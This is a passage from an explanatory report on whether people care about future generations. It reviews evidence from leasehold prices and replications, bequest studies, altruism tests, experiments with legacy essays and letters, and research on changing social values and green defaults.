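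Giglio and colleagues found a gap of 10% to 15%, or £30,000 to £45,000 on the same flat. A 15% gap implies that r − g is 1.9%, and adding back rent growth gives a discount rate of 2.6%. They report that buyers discount payments more than 100 years away at less than 2.6%. That fits the upper end of their range of gaps, since a 10% gap would imply a rate of 3.0%.

The next table compares the price gaps in nearly 1.4 million sales of British flats between 2004 and 2013 with the formula's predictions. The predictions are this report's own calculations and use the approximate midpoint of each range.

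| Years left on the lease | Price gap found | Predicted if r − g = 5.8% | Predicted if r − g = 1.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 99 | 16% | 0.5% | 18% |
| 100 to 124 | 10% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 125 to 149 | 8% | less than 0.1% | 7% |
| 150 to 300 | 3% | about 0 | 1% |
| 700 or more | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

In Singapore, leases with 96 to 100 years left sold for 11.8% less than freeholds. Researchers at the National University of Singapore also found low and declining discount rates in the country's condominium sales between 1995 and 2015.

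A constant discount rate cannot explain both the large price gaps and the high average return on housing. Giglio and colleagues inferred that the market discounts rent heavily over the next few decades and lightly after that. They matched the market's prices with a formula that combines a hyperbola with a constant rate, but did not claim that buyers think this way. House prices tend to fall in wars and financial crises, so the estimated rate includes compensation for risk and does not measure pure time preference.

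### A replication that weakens the result

Flats with short leases may also differ from flats with long ones in other ways. A flat in a modern block with a 125-year lease and a flat in a converted Victorian house with a 999-year lease could sell for different prices for reasons unrelated to when the leases end.

Giglio and colleagues checked for this in several ways. In about 29,000 London rental listings, they found no systematic difference in rent between short leaseholds, long leaseholds and freeholds, which suggests that tenants considered the homes equally good. They also compared flats whose leases were originally the same length, and the price gap for flats with 80 to 99 years left shrank only from 16% to 13%.

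Silva and Szumilo (2026), in *Rates of discount past*, repeated the British analysis with newly available public records for the same places and years. They also found that flats with shorter leases sell for less. But the link disappeared when they controlled for the original length of the lease, or when they compared flats within the same building. Neither control had made much difference in the original study. When they divided the leases into narrower ranges, the estimates became noisy and did not fully fit a constant discount rate.

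Controlling for a lease's original length leaves few useful comparisons, because the original length largely determines how many years remain. Among flats with 125 to 150 years left, Giglio and colleagues found that only 3% had started with more than 150. A real effect could therefore be hard to detect, so the replication doesn't prove that buyers ignore the distant future. But it does remove much of the reason to trust 2.6% as an estimate of how they value it, since differences between buildings could have produced the original gap.

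Lease extensions can avoid this problem because the building stays the same while the lease gets longer. In *Dynamics of the Long Term Housing Yield*, Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian (2025) studied more than 130,000 extensions, most of which added about 90 years. They compared the growth in each flat's price with that of similar flats whose leases were not extended at the same time. This comparison could mislead if owners renovated when they extended, but they found no sign of this in property listings, and rents grew equally in both groups.

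They estimated that r − g was about 5.2% between 2000 and 2006 and fell to 2.7% by 2024. In the formula, those rates give gaps of about 0.6% and 7% for a 100-year lease. The 5.2% estimate is far from the 1.9% that Giglio and colleagues needed, even though their data began in 2004. *The Time Value of Housing* (Bracke, Pinchbeck and Wyatt, 2017) compared flats on the same street and found a rate much closer to the original result, 2% at 100 years for sales between 2004 and 2013. But for sales between 1987 and 1992, the rates were on average 1.6 percentage points higher.

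The rate depends on both the method and the decade. Bäcker-Peral and colleagues also found that the rate closely followed long-term bond yields. People's concern for those who will live in the next century is unlikely to rise and fall with bond yields, so something other than moral attitudes probably drives most of the change.

### Why a selfish buyer pays for the next century

Even a perfect estimate of the discount rate would not show that buyers care about future people. Suppose a woman with no children wants a flat for ten years and does not care what happens to it afterwards. She could buy the freehold for £300,000 or, at the 10% gap in the table, a lease with 105 years left on an identical flat for £270,000. If freehold prices stay the same, she can sell the freehold for £300,000 in ten years. The lease will then have 95 years left and, at a 16% gap, will sell for £252,000, which is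 £18,000 less than she paid.

The freehold costs her £30,000 more today and brings in £48,000 more when she sells, a return of 4.8% a year. If her savings would earn less than that, she should buy the freehold. She pays for the flat's rental value in the next century because her buyer will pay for it, and that buyer will pay because someone else will buy the flat later. Each of them can therefore pay for it without caring about the people who will live there in 2126.

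Those people don't receive the rent either. Whoever owns the flat in 2126 will collect rent from its residents or save rent by living there. A buyer who values that income highly puts a high value on a claim against future residents, which is very different from leaving them something.

We can therefore learn little from the leasehold evidence about care for descendants, and nothing about care for strangers. A buyer who plans to leave the flat to her daughter may have an extra reason to want a freehold, but the price does not show how many buyers think this way. Giglio and colleagues wanted to rule out differences in bequest motives as an explanation for the price gap, and found that freehold and leasehold owners had very similar incomes and other characteristics. Market rates matter to governments that compare the cost of climate policy with its later benefits, but using them this way raises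 a separate moral question.

### Savings left on purpose and by accident

An inheritance at least goes to someone else, but the person who left it may not have meant to leave anything. A retired woman of 80 with $100,000 may be saving it to pay her bills until she is 95. If she dies at 85, her son inherits what is left, although she would have spent it if she had lived longer.

*To Leave or Not to Leave* (Kopczuk and Lupton, 2007) uses the spending of retired single Americans in the late 1990s to separate intended bequests from accidental ones. People who want to leave money should spend less than others with the same wealth, income and life expectancy. The economist Michael Hurd had earlier assumed that parents have a bequest motive and nobody else does. He found that parents ran down their wealth faster than people without children, and later estimated that the motive was trivial.

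Kopczuk and Lupton dropped that assumption. They modelled households with and without a bequest motive, and used spending to estimate how likely each household was to have one. They concluded that about 75% had a bequest motive and that it reduced those households' spending by about 25% on average.

They also estimated that single people aged 70 and older would leave 78% of their wealth to others, and that the bequest motive accounted for 53% of that amount. So people intended to leave about 41% of their wealth, and another 37% would pass on only because they died before spending it. Treating all inherited wealth as a sign of concern for the next generation would overstate that concern by nearly a factor of two.

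The bequest motive greatly reduced spending among people with more than $100,000 and had almost no effect among those with less than $25,000. Poor people who leave nothing may still care about their families as much as rich people do.

People may hold on to wealth because they want to leave a bequest or because they fear medical bills, and their spending alone cannot show why. Kopczuk and Lupton found that people who expected higher medical costs were no more likely to spend as if they had a bequest motive. They also found that people who spent as if they had this motive reported a higher chance of leaving a bequest.

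Later work supports the view that many bequests are intentional. An annuity pays an income for life in return for a lump sum, which removes the risk of outliving one's savings. People who care only about their own spending should find this attractive, but most retirees don't buy one. *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks* (Lockwood, 2018) found that a model of purely selfish saving fits retirees' choices badly, while one in which bequests are a luxury fits well. On this account, people hold on to savings for old age partly because they are glad for their heirs to have whatever is left.

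Gifts made before death are more direct evidence than bequests, which may just be savings that people died too early to spend. Kvaerner (2023), in *How large are bequest motives?*, analysed the transfers of 700,000 people to see what they did after a diagnosis that shortened their life expectancy. Such a diagnosis made people more likely to give wealth to the next generation and increased the amount they gave. People with more severe illnesses gave more, regardless of how much care they were likely to need from relatives, which makes it less plausible that parents were simply paying for help.

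Netspar's *Giving with a warm hand* describes research in the Netherlands that reached a similar conclusion. People who die of a terminal illness there have less wealth at death. Medical bills are unlikely to be the reason because patients pay little themselves. Sick people also tend to spend less on other things, so gifts are a more likely explanation.

These studies show that many people want to pass on wealth, usually to their families. But most of the people who receive it are already alive. When someone dies at 85, her children may be in their fifties, so her bequest is weak evidence of how much she cares about people born in the next century.

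### Testing whether families act as one household

Economists often model a family as a single household that lives forever, in which parents care about their children's welfare as well as their own. If this model were accurate, a parent's concern would extend indefinitely into the future, because her children would also care about their own children.

The model makes a testable prediction: if income shifts from a parent to a child the parent is supporting, the parent's gift should fall by exactly the amount that shifted. Suppose a mother has $80,000, her son has $40,000, and she gives him $20,000 so that each has $60,000. If her income falls by $10,000 and his rises by $10,000, the family's total is unchanged, so she should now give him $10,000, which again leaves each with $60,000.

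According to Kopczuk and Lupton's review, Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1997) found that parents do not reduce their gifts as altruism predicts when a child's long-term income rises, and considered this a strong rejection of altruism between generations. The review also describes a study by Wilhelm, who linked estate tax records to the tax returns of parents and children. His evidence did not fit the prediction that altruistic parents leave more to a poorer child to make up the difference. In Kopczuk and Lupton's own data, people with better-off children seemed somewhat less likely to have a bequest motive, as altruism would predict, but the difference was not statistically significant.

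They therefore favour an "egoistic" motive, in which a person gets satisfaction from leaving wealth regardless of how it affects the heir. Parents might instead use the promise of an inheritance to secure attention and care, but people with a child living nearby were only slightly more likely to have a bequest motive, and that difference could also be due to chance.

These tests reject a strict model in which parents adjust every gift to balance the family's finances. They do not show that parents do not love their children. A mother who went without holidays for years to build her estate would still fail the test if she divided it equally because anything else would seem unfair.

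The results, however, weaken the idea that people's concern for their children extends through them to later generations. If a mother doesn't adjust her gifts to how her son is doing, we have little reason to assume that she adjusts them to how his grandchildren will live.

### Leaving money to strangers

Studies of bequest motives usually measure how much a person leaves rather than who receives it. Kopczuk and Lupton's model treats $50,000 left to a daughter the same as $50,000 left to a charity that restores wetlands. The model implies that 63% of people without children have a bequest motive. People evidently don't need to have children to want to leave money behind, though the money may go to a niece or a friend.

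A gift to an environmental charity could be better evidence of concern for strangers. If the charity buys a forest and protects it permanently, most of the people who benefit may be unborn and unrelated to the donor. The gift also leaves less for her heirs, so it shows how she weighs strangers against her family.

But the bequest costs the donor less than a gift made at 40, because she could not have used the money after her death. It can also cost her heirs less than the charity receives. Britain taxes large estates at 40% but exempts gifts to charity, so leaving £100 to a charity can cost the heirs only £60. She may also have given the money to help the forest's animals or the neighbours who walk there today, or out of a legacy motive, the wish to be remembered or to leave something lasting. To learn how much she cared about future people, a researcher would need to know what she hoped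 the gift would achieve as well as how much she left.

### Parents and people without children

If concern for descendants made people care about the future in general, parents should behave differently from people without children. Kopczuk and Lupton estimated that 79% of people with children had a bequest motive, compared with 63% of those without, but the difference was only marginally significant. The American and British surveys about saving lives also gave conflicting results on whether parents give more weight than other people do to lives saved in the future.

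None of this shows that parents act more sustainably. Saving for one's children can conflict with using fewer resources. Suppose the fishing-town resident can catch an extra £1,000 worth of fish this year and save the money for her daughter. If she leaves the fish to breed, they will eventually be worth £3,000, but the town's 300 families will share the catch and her daughter will receive £10, so if she thinks only of her daughter, she should catch the fish now.

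She would choose differently if the town had a binding catch limit, because other families would then also leave fish for her daughter. Parents may therefore have good reason to vote for sustainable policies even when they don't behave more sustainably on their own.

Simply comparing parents with other people would also be misleading, because the two groups differ in age, income and free time, and children add to a household's heating, laundry and travel. A better study would measure the same people's resource use and support for costly public policies before and after they had a first child. If support rose but resource use did not fall, parenthood could have strengthened their concern without making their daily lives more sustainable.

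## Trials that try to raise concern for future people

If most people already care somewhat about future people, a short prompt might be enough to make them act on that concern. Psychologists have tried essays, letters, videos, thought exercises and corrected statistics. They usually give one of these to participants chosen at random, then ask everyone about climate change and invite them to donate money.

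Most of the effects are around 0.2 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who received the prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen person who did not about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the prompt did nothing.

### Essays about being remembered

Some of these trials appeal to the legacy motive. Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) recruited 312 Americans online for *How Will I Be Remembered?* and asked some of them to write about what they wanted future generations to remember them for. The essay took six and a half minutes on average. The other participants wrote nothing. Everyone then answered questions about climate change and decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to give to an environmental charity.

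The essay writers pledged an average of $3.34 and the others $2.31, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. The writers also planned to do more for the climate over the next month (0.36) and expressed somewhat stronger beliefs about climate change (0.23).

If the researchers drew a single winner by lottery, as they did in a pilot study, pledging an extra $1.03 cost a participant only about a third of a cent on average. The comparison group wrote nothing, so spending a few minutes writing about any good deed might have raised pledges as much. Writing the essay strengthened people's reported wish to leave a legacy by 0.27 standard deviations, but the evidence that this wish led to the larger donations was weak.

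A legacy can mean having an effect on later people or being admired by them. *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation* (Zha, Li and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment that separated the two, with 230 people in China. One group wrote about the impact they wanted to have, and another wrote about how they wanted to be remembered. Both groups and a comparison group then played a version of the Intergenerational Goods Game, in which each participant had two virtual partners. Each player had ten tokens, and the next generation received resources only if the three players together put at least 15 tokens into a "forest" account.

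The comparison group gave an average of 5.67 tokens, those who wrote about being remembered gave 6.01, and those who wrote about their impact gave 6.48. Only the impact group gave significantly more than the comparison group. Zha and colleagues conclude that the wish to have an impact matters, rather than the wish to be remembered. But the two essay groups differed by only 0.47 tokens, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. As the researchers acknowledge, the players were also anonymous, so they had little hope of being remembered for what they gave.

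In another experiment, Zha and colleagues had 180 people read a description of nature. Those whose version emphasised the word "our" gave 6.74 tokens on average, compared with 6.30 for those who read a neutral text. In both experiments, even the comparison groups gave more than five tokens on average, which was an equal share of the 15 required.

### Letters, videos and a page of philosophy

In *Responsibility to future generations*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test that included the legacy essay. They argued that feeling responsible for future generations could motivate people who dislike talk of climate change. In an earlier survey they ran, Republicans felt considerably more responsible for protecting future generations than for reducing climate change, while Democrats rated the two more similarly.

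They divided 3,175 Americans at random into six groups. The comparison group wrote about their morning and evening routines, which controls for the effort of writing. The other groups did one of the following:

- wrote a letter to someone born that year, 2022, who would be 28 in 2050, about what the writer could do now to help create a sustainable future for them
- wrote the legacy essay that Zaval and colleagues had used
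- wrote about sacrifices that past generations had made and how they themselves had benefited
- watched a one-minute video about preserving the Grand Canyon
- read 385 words from *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, arguing that future people count.

The table shows each group's difference from the comparison group, in standard deviations except in the last column. "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

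| Prompt | Felt responsibility to future generations | Intention to act | Support for environmental policy | Extra donation out of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.18 | $0.49 |
| Legacy essay | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 (n.s.) | $0.26 (n.s.) |
| Past sacrifices | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.02 (n.s.) | $0.16 (n.s.) |
| Video | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 (n.s.) | $0.23 (n.s.) |
| MacAskill passage | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.14 | $0.14 (n.s.) |

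All five prompts made people feel more responsible and say they would do more, but only the letter increased donations. Even that result is uncertain, because testing five prompts makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. The letter's p-value of 0.012 is slightly above the 0.01 threshold that a standard correction for five tests would require.

The legacy essay's effect on donations did not replicate. The 95% interval for the extra donation ran from minus 11 cents to 64 cents, so an effect as large as the original $1.03 is unlikely. Syropoulos and colleagues list the essay among the prompts that increased policy support, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.073).

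The letter may also have raised scores for reasons that have little to do with concern for future people. Participants had to describe in it what they could do for sustainability, shortly before answering a survey about what they intended to do. Anyone who wanted to appear consistent would report stronger intentions, which may be why the letter's effect on intentions was more than twice that of any other prompt. The letter group was also the smallest, with 478 people compared with 552 in the comparison group. This could be chance, but if some people quit rather than write a letter, those who stayed may have been more willing to make an effort in general.

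The letter's recipient was also already alive. A letter to a baby born in 2022 may make the future feel more real, but it doesn't show how people would respond to someone who won't be born until 2150.

### Correcting beliefs and making the trade-off explicit

People might also hold back because they think few others care. American psychologists tested this in eight studies with 6,464 people, using proposals to protect future generations through government. One proposal would give Congress a tool to assess how legislation affects later generations. In a representative survey, about 70% or more of respondents supported each of 20 such proposals, and people in a separate sample greatly underestimated that support.

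The psychologists then showed some of 796 participants bar charts of the true support for ten of the proposals. These participants estimated public support at 76% on average, compared with 50% among those who saw no charts. Their own support was also higher, at 5.03 versus 4.71 on a six-point scale, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations.

That is larger than any effect on policy support in the table above. But the proposals did not include a price. A score of 4 also already meant "somewhat support", so the charts mainly made supporters more enthusiastic. Some participants may also have been agreeing with a majority they had just seen. The trial did not test whether participants would act on their support, such as by writing to a politician.

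The same psychologists tried the exercise about a child and broken glass, described earlier, on a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans. It raised concern for future generations by 0.32 standard deviations. Support for ten proposals rose by only 0.06, which could easily be chance, although it had risen by 0.21 in a previous online sample. Raising people's concern therefore doesn't reliably change the policies they support. The charts seem to have worked better, but the two trials used different samples and proposals.

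Another approach is to ask people to divide resources between generations. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, the study that told participants how many descendants they could expect over 250 years, found that this task increased support for climate policy. The task makes people confront the trade-off between generations, but it also makes them think about their own family, and either could explain the increase.

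### Eleven interventions in 63 countries

Prompts are hard to compare across separate studies because the participants, tasks and measures differ. A tournament avoids this by testing many prompts at once on the same outcomes. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament of 11 interventions that experts had proposed. According to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data, 258 researchers collected usable answers from 59,508 people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023.

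The most effective intervention depended on the outcome measured. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it the most (by 2.3%), while writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most (by 2.6%). Provoking negative emotions had the largest effect on willingness to share climate information (12.1%). The effects were largely limited to people who were not already sceptical about climate change.

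The last outcome required effort from participants, who could search pages of numbers for particular digits. The researchers had a tree planted for each page a participant completed. None of the 11 interventions increased the number of trees planted, and several reduced it.

Fatigue may explain part of the reduction, because people who have just written a letter have less patience for a tedious task. Some may also have felt that they had already done their share. Neither explanation suggests that the interventions made people care less, but either would be a problem for a campaign that asks people to read or write something in order to get them to act afterwards.

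The tree task is a stricter test than the donations because completing a page of numbers takes real time. Syropoulos and colleagues paid the $10 bonus to only one of more than 3,000 participants, so the extra 49 cents that letter writers pledged cost them less than a fiftieth of a cent on average. As described earlier, people with impartial concern did more of a similar task, so concern and effort are correlated. But a prompt lasting a few minutes apparently can't create the kind of concern that makes people work harder.

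In a later tournament, reported in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, some strategies motivated action better than others. Telling people the size of their carbon footprint did not change what they did, even though the US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund promote footprint calculators.

### Paying people and telling them who comes next

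Governments often pay people to choose greener products, which could protect later generations even if no one cares about them. *When money is not enough* (Testori and Lo Iacono, 2026) compared the effects of money and awareness of a later group in two preregistered online experiments. The first had 1,167 American participants, and the second used the same design with 1,093 participants.

Groups of four shared a pool of 100 units for ten rounds. In each round, each player could take 11%, 5% or none of the pool, and the rest then grew by 30%. The pool grew by 4% in a round if all four took 5%, and shrank by more than a quarter if all four took 11%. Players earned a bonus based on what they took, about $5.50 on average.

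Some groups received a subsidy that raised a player's earnings by a third whenever she took 5% of the pool, so she earned 6.7%, still much less than the 11% she could have taken. Other groups learned that new players would inherit the pool if at least 20 units remained at the end, and would otherwise earn nothing. A third set had both the subsidy and the new players, and a fourth had neither.

The table shows the increase over groups that had neither, in percentage points, with the first experiment before the second.

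| | Choices of the 5% option | Groups that left at least 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | 13.0 and 11.5 | 1.6 and 13.7 (both n.s.) |
| Later players | 10.9 and 10.3 | 21.6 and 21.2 |
| Both | 18.1 and 15.9 | 25.0 and 27.3 |

Subsidising players and having them know about later players had similar effects on how often they took 5%, but only the latter clearly increased the chance that a pool survived. Players who knew about later players were also about 3 percentage points more likely than subsidised players to take nothing, a choice the subsidy did not reward.

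Testori and Lo Iacono conclude that the combination works best. That holds fairly well for individual choices, but for the survival of the pool, the combination was not significantly better than having later players alone. The comparison also depends on the size of the subsidy. It would have taken a subsidy of 120% for taking 5% to pay as much as taking 11% in the same round, so the experiments don't show what a generous payment would achieve.

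The pool was also much easier to preserve in this game than in Hauser and colleagues' game, where almost every pool collapsed when there was no vote. Here, moderate restraint by some players could save the pool even if others were greedy. If two players took 11% in every round and the other two took 5%, 29 units would remain after ten rounds, enough for the next group.

These experiments are the best evidence here that concern for later people changes behaviour when money is at stake, but they are weaker evidence about persuasion. In groups without later players, nobody inherited the pool, so even a person who cared about the future had no one to save it for. The experiments show that people hold back more when someone will benefit. Changing behaviour through a campaign is harder, because the audience already knows that future people will exist. Testori and Lo Iacono acknowledge that differences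 outside the game may be smaller. Some of the effect may also come from having a clear goal, because the researchers reminded the groups with successors about the 20-unit target and showed them after each round whether they were meeting it.

### New values or a reminder of old ones

Nobody knows whether any of these effects last. Zaval and colleagues measured legacy motives about eight minutes after the essay, and the whole study by Syropoulos and colleagues took about seven. Both teams say the duration of the effects still needs to be studied. Concern for future generations was highly stable in the two studies described earlier that followed people for a year. Those participants received none of these prompts, but such stability makes it less likely that a few minutes of writing would change someone's concern for long.

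Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find. This is a serious problem for the letter, which mentions sustainability, but less so for the legacy essay, the essay about past sacrifices and the passage from MacAskill, which were not about the climate. Those three still raised intentions to act by about 0.2 standard deviations, so guessing about the climate probably can't explain the whole effect. But participants could easily tell that the researchers approved of concern for others, and saying they would buy greener products was an easy way to show that concern.

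Zaval and colleagues describe the essay as bringing out a motive that people already had, and do not claim to have changed anyone's values. Most people do seem to have some concern for future generations. Syropoulos and colleagues analysed surveys of 109,513 Europeans from 2009 to 2011, which asked whether reforms that help future generations are needed even if people today have to give something up. A majority agreed in 33 of 34 countries. The exception was Latvia, where 48% agreed.

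If a prompt only reminds people of a value, it should work mainly on those who already hold that value, and its effect should fade when their attention moves on. The weak effects on climate sceptics in the 63-country tournament fit the first prediction, though sceptics may value future people as much as anyone and doubt that climate policy would help them. Researchers could test the second prediction by contacting participants a month later for an apparently unrelated survey and asking them to give up time or money. The effect of corrected statistics might last longer than that of an essay because the statistics change a belief about other people, which someone can remember without feeling moved.

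A reminder that fades within an hour could still matter if it came just before a decision that is hard to reverse. For example, residents of the fishing town could write about their legacy on the morning of the vote on closing the spawning grounds. If they then approved a binding closure, it would remain in force after the feeling had faded.

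## Whether a whole society's values can be moved towards sustainability

A fishing town can close its spawning grounds with a single vote, but the closure has to last for decades, through elections and bad seasons. It would be more likely to last if most residents saw leaving fish for future generations as part of living decently. But such values are harder to change than a taste for a product or an opinion about a tax.

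### A dispute among conservation scientists

Many conservationists have hoped to change society's values since at least 1949, when the American ecologist Aldo Leopold called for a "land ethic". *Why social values cannot be changed for the sake of conservation* (Manfredo, Bruskotter and colleagues, 2017) argues that such efforts are unlikely to work. Most people form their values in youth and keep them for life. Those values also shape a society's laws, working habits and stories, so a campaign would have to change the groups and institutions around a person as well as the person.

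Short-lived changes are easier to find. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans put more weight on social order and less on economic security, but four years later their priorities had returned to their earlier levels. The values of ethnic Finns who moved from Russia to Finland changed at first, then reverted within two years.

According to Manfredo and colleagues, lasting shifts in values happen when people's circumstances change on a large scale. Settlers in the American West had to be self-sufficient, so they came to prize independence and taught it to their children. The researchers advise conservationists to work with the values people already have. For example, Maasai warriors in Kenya traditionally won prestige by killing lions. One programme recruited them to protect lions instead and made sure the new role carried the same prestige.

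Ives and Fischer, in *The self-sabotage of conservation*, replied that this advice would limit conservation to small gains. Carbon payments and subsidies for greener farming leave a society's goals as they are, and in their view those goals are a root cause of the extinction crisis. They also think people can change faster than Manfredo and colleagues suggest, and cite a study in which discussion with others influenced participants' values about nature. They argue that the lack of documented cases of deliberate change is not evidence that such change is impossible. They write that women would still be unable to vote if earlier campaigners had accepted that social values cannot change.

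That example shows that a society's values can change within a few decades and that campaigners can take part in the change. It does not show how much they contributed, because women's work and education were also changing at the time.

*Revisiting the challenge of intentional value shift*, a rejoinder by Manfredo, Bruskotter and colleagues, argues that new behaviour usually comes before new values. People adopt a practice because it is useful, it becomes routine, and they come to value it. The paper also warns that governments cannot foresee the results of forcing a change. China's one-child policy reduced births, though births might have fallen anyway. The policy also led to sex-selective abortion and weakened the tradition of caring for elderly parents, because there were fewer children to provide care.

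But if values follow behaviour, a government that changes behaviour for long enough may also change values. The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, though they still differ on whether anyone can steer such a change well enough to make it worth attempting.

### How values shift between generations

The best-known evidence of slow change comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. From 1970 onwards, he asked Western Europeans in surveys to choose the most important goals for their country. He classed people as materialist if they chose keeping order and fighting rising prices, and as postmaterialist if they chose free speech and giving people more say in government. In the early 1970s materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one, but by 2000 the two groups were roughly equal.

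Much of this shift happened because younger generations replaced older ones, rather than because people changed their minds. Those who grew up in the prosperity after the Second World War were more often postmaterialist, and they largely remained so as they aged. For example, if 20% of people born before 1945 and 50% of those born later were postmaterialist, and nobody changed, the postmaterialist share would be 29% when the older group made up 70% of adults. About 40 years later, when that group had shrunk to 20% of adults, the share would be 44%.

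The shift can also reverse. In 2017 Inglehart and Pippa Norris described a "silent revolution in reverse" in rich countries, where job insecurity and rising inequality had made people feel less secure and more receptive to authoritarian parties. If security produces postmaterialist values, a government that wants those values to last has to keep people secure. Countries also start with different values. Inglehart and Baker followed 65 countries over 20 years and, as Manfredo and colleagues recount, found that their values changed without converging.

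The shift towards postmaterialist values does not guarantee sustainability either. These values predicted concern for the environment across 26 countries, but global extraction of raw materials rose greatly over the same decades. Growing wealth seems to have made people both more willing to protect nature and able to consume more of it. Inglehart's questions also did not mention future generations, so someone could give them little thought and still be a firm postmaterialist.

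Oded Galor and Ömer Özak looked much further back in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference* (2016). They reasoned that farming rewards patience more in places where crops yield a lot for the months they spend in the ground. People there who invest and wait do well, and their habits spread. After 1492, European voyages carried crops between continents and changed what farmers in each region could grow. This helped them separate the effect of the crops from that of other features of the land.

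Researchers found a stronger long-term orientation today in populations whose ancestors farmed land with higher potential returns. The pattern also appeared among migrants' children, who grew up far from that land, so families probably passed the trait on.

If this is right, a trait can outlive the conditions that produced it by centuries, which supports Manfredo and colleagues. But it also means patience originally responded to incentives. The study concerns only patience and thrift, which earlier sections showed are only loosely related to concern for strangers who are not yet born.

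### When a policy changes what people want

Most economic analysis of climate policy assumes that a tax changes prices but not people's preferences. Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences*, instead treat preferences as endogenous, meaning that the policy itself can change them. People might take a carbon tax as a sign that pollution is wrong and want more strongly to avoid it, which economists call crowding in. Or they might feel that they have paid for the right to pollute, which is called crowding out.

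Suppose that a clean good and a polluting good each cost £1. A shopper gives the clean good a weight α and the polluting one a weight 1 − α. In one numerical version of the model, the tax that makes her buy equal amounts of both satisfies

1 + tax = √((1 − α) ÷ α)

If α stays at 0.3 whatever the tax, the rate has to be 53% to meet the target. If every 10 percentage points of tax also raise α by 0.01, a tax of 39% is enough, because it lifts α to about 0.34. If every 10 points lower α by 0.01 instead, the tax has to reach 100%, which lowers α to 0.2. If every 10 points lower α by 0.015, no tax rate will meet the target, because each increase weakens her liking for the clean good by more than the higher price can offset.

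Mattauch and colleagues therefore argue that a government with a fixed climate target should set a lower carbon price if the price strengthens people's green preferences and a higher one if it weakens them. The evidence they review is mixed. In a study of food choices, a carbon price of £19 a tonne weakened people's own motivation so much that the price would have had to rise by up to £48 to compensate. Ireland's tax on plastic bags seems to have strengthened environmental values. In Sweden and British Columbia, drivers responded more to a carbon tax than to an equal rise in the price of petrol. This could be because the tax strengthened their green preferences, or because they noticed it more or expected it to last longer than an ordinary price rise.

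Roads and railways may shape preferences too. People who move from an American city with good public transport to one built around cars tend to own fewer cars than their new neighbours. If living with trains leads people to like them, a standard assessment of a new line understates its value because it leaves out the preferences of later passengers. But people who disliked driving may have chosen cities with good public transport in the first place.

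These examples are better evidence about tastes and habits than about values. The model uses a single number, α, for all of them, which simplifies the mathematics, but a person can get used to the train without caring any more about the climate. That may not matter for setting a tax, but it does if the government later wants the same person to support a costly policy unrelated to trains.

### Two stable states

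Companies also respond to what people want. *The Political Economics of Green Transitions* (Besley and Persson, 2023) models an economy in which consumers hold either green or "brown" values and firms use either a clean technology or a cheaper, polluting one.

When more consumers hold green values, green goods sell better, and more firms find it profitable to switch to making them. Green-minded consumers then have more of the goods they like, so holding green values becomes more rewarding, and parents are more likely to pass those values on. This raises demand for green goods again. The loop can also run in reverse, with fewer green consumers leading to fewer green firms.

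An example with invented numbers shows why this produces two stable states. Suppose the share of green firms is always 10 percentage points below the share of green consumers, because clean production costs more. Suppose also that the share of green consumers rises by one point in the next generation for each point by which the share of green firms exceeds 50%, and falls by one point for each point below 50%.

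| | Start | After one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A, green consumers | 65% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Town A, green firms | 55% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Town B, green consumers | 55% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Town B, green firms | 45% | 40% | 30% | 10% |

The towns start only 10 points apart, but everyone in Town A ends up with green values, while no one in Town B will have them after a fourth generation. The tipping point is 60% green consumers, and each generation doubles a town's distance from it. A campaign that raised Town B from 55% to 59% would have no lasting effect, but one that raised it to 61% would eventually spread green values to the whole town.

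Now suppose that Town B taxes polluting goods, which leads another 15% of its firms to switch. Green firms then make up 60% instead of 45%, and green consumers rise to 65% in the next generation. The town could abolish the tax and still follow the same path as Town A. In this example, a temporary policy permanently changes people's values.

Besley and Persson are less hopeful about real governments. Firms in their model choose a technology based on the profits they expect later, so today's tax doesn't affect that choice unless they think it will last. A government cannot bind its successors. The United States, for example, joined the Paris climate agreement under President Obama and left under President Trump. A society can therefore stay in the brown state even when nearly everyone would be better off in the green one. Lobbying makes this more likely if polluting firms are better organised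 than clean ones. Subsidies for firms that adopt clean technology can help, because they directly change how many firms will be green in the next period.

The model shows that such traps are possible, but not that any actual country is in one. Nobody knows where a real tipping point lies, and real societies contain a stable mixture of views that the basic model rules out. The model also does not specify why its green consumers prefer green goods, so it does not explain how concern for future people spreads.

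### Green electricity without green values

People can also act sustainably without changing their values. Scientific American's *The Power of the Nudge to Change Our Energy Future* describes a study in which 7% of households bought a renewable electricity contract when they had to ask for it. When households were enrolled automatically and had to opt out, about 70% had the contract.

If the two groups of households were otherwise alike, about 7 in 100 wanted green power enough to ask for it, and about 30 in 100 objected enough to refuse it. The other 63 took whichever contract the company gave them. Changing the default could therefore multiply the number of green contracts by ten without changing anyone's values.

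*Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults* (2021) reports on more than 200,000 households and 8,000 businesses in Switzerland. About 80% of customers stayed with the green default, and its effect was largely stable for at least four years. The researchers found no sign that customers used the green contract as an excuse to behave worse in other ways.

Customers may have kept green power for those four years because they approved of it or because they weren't paying attention. To find out which, a company could later ask every customer to choose a contract, with no default. If most chose green power after years of having it, their preferences might have changed, as Manfredo and colleagues' account of routine would predict. A researcher could also check whether these customers became more willing to pay for other environmental policies. Ghesla, Grieder and Schmitz (2019) noted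 in *Nudge for Good* that researchers knew little about how defaults affect people's later choices.

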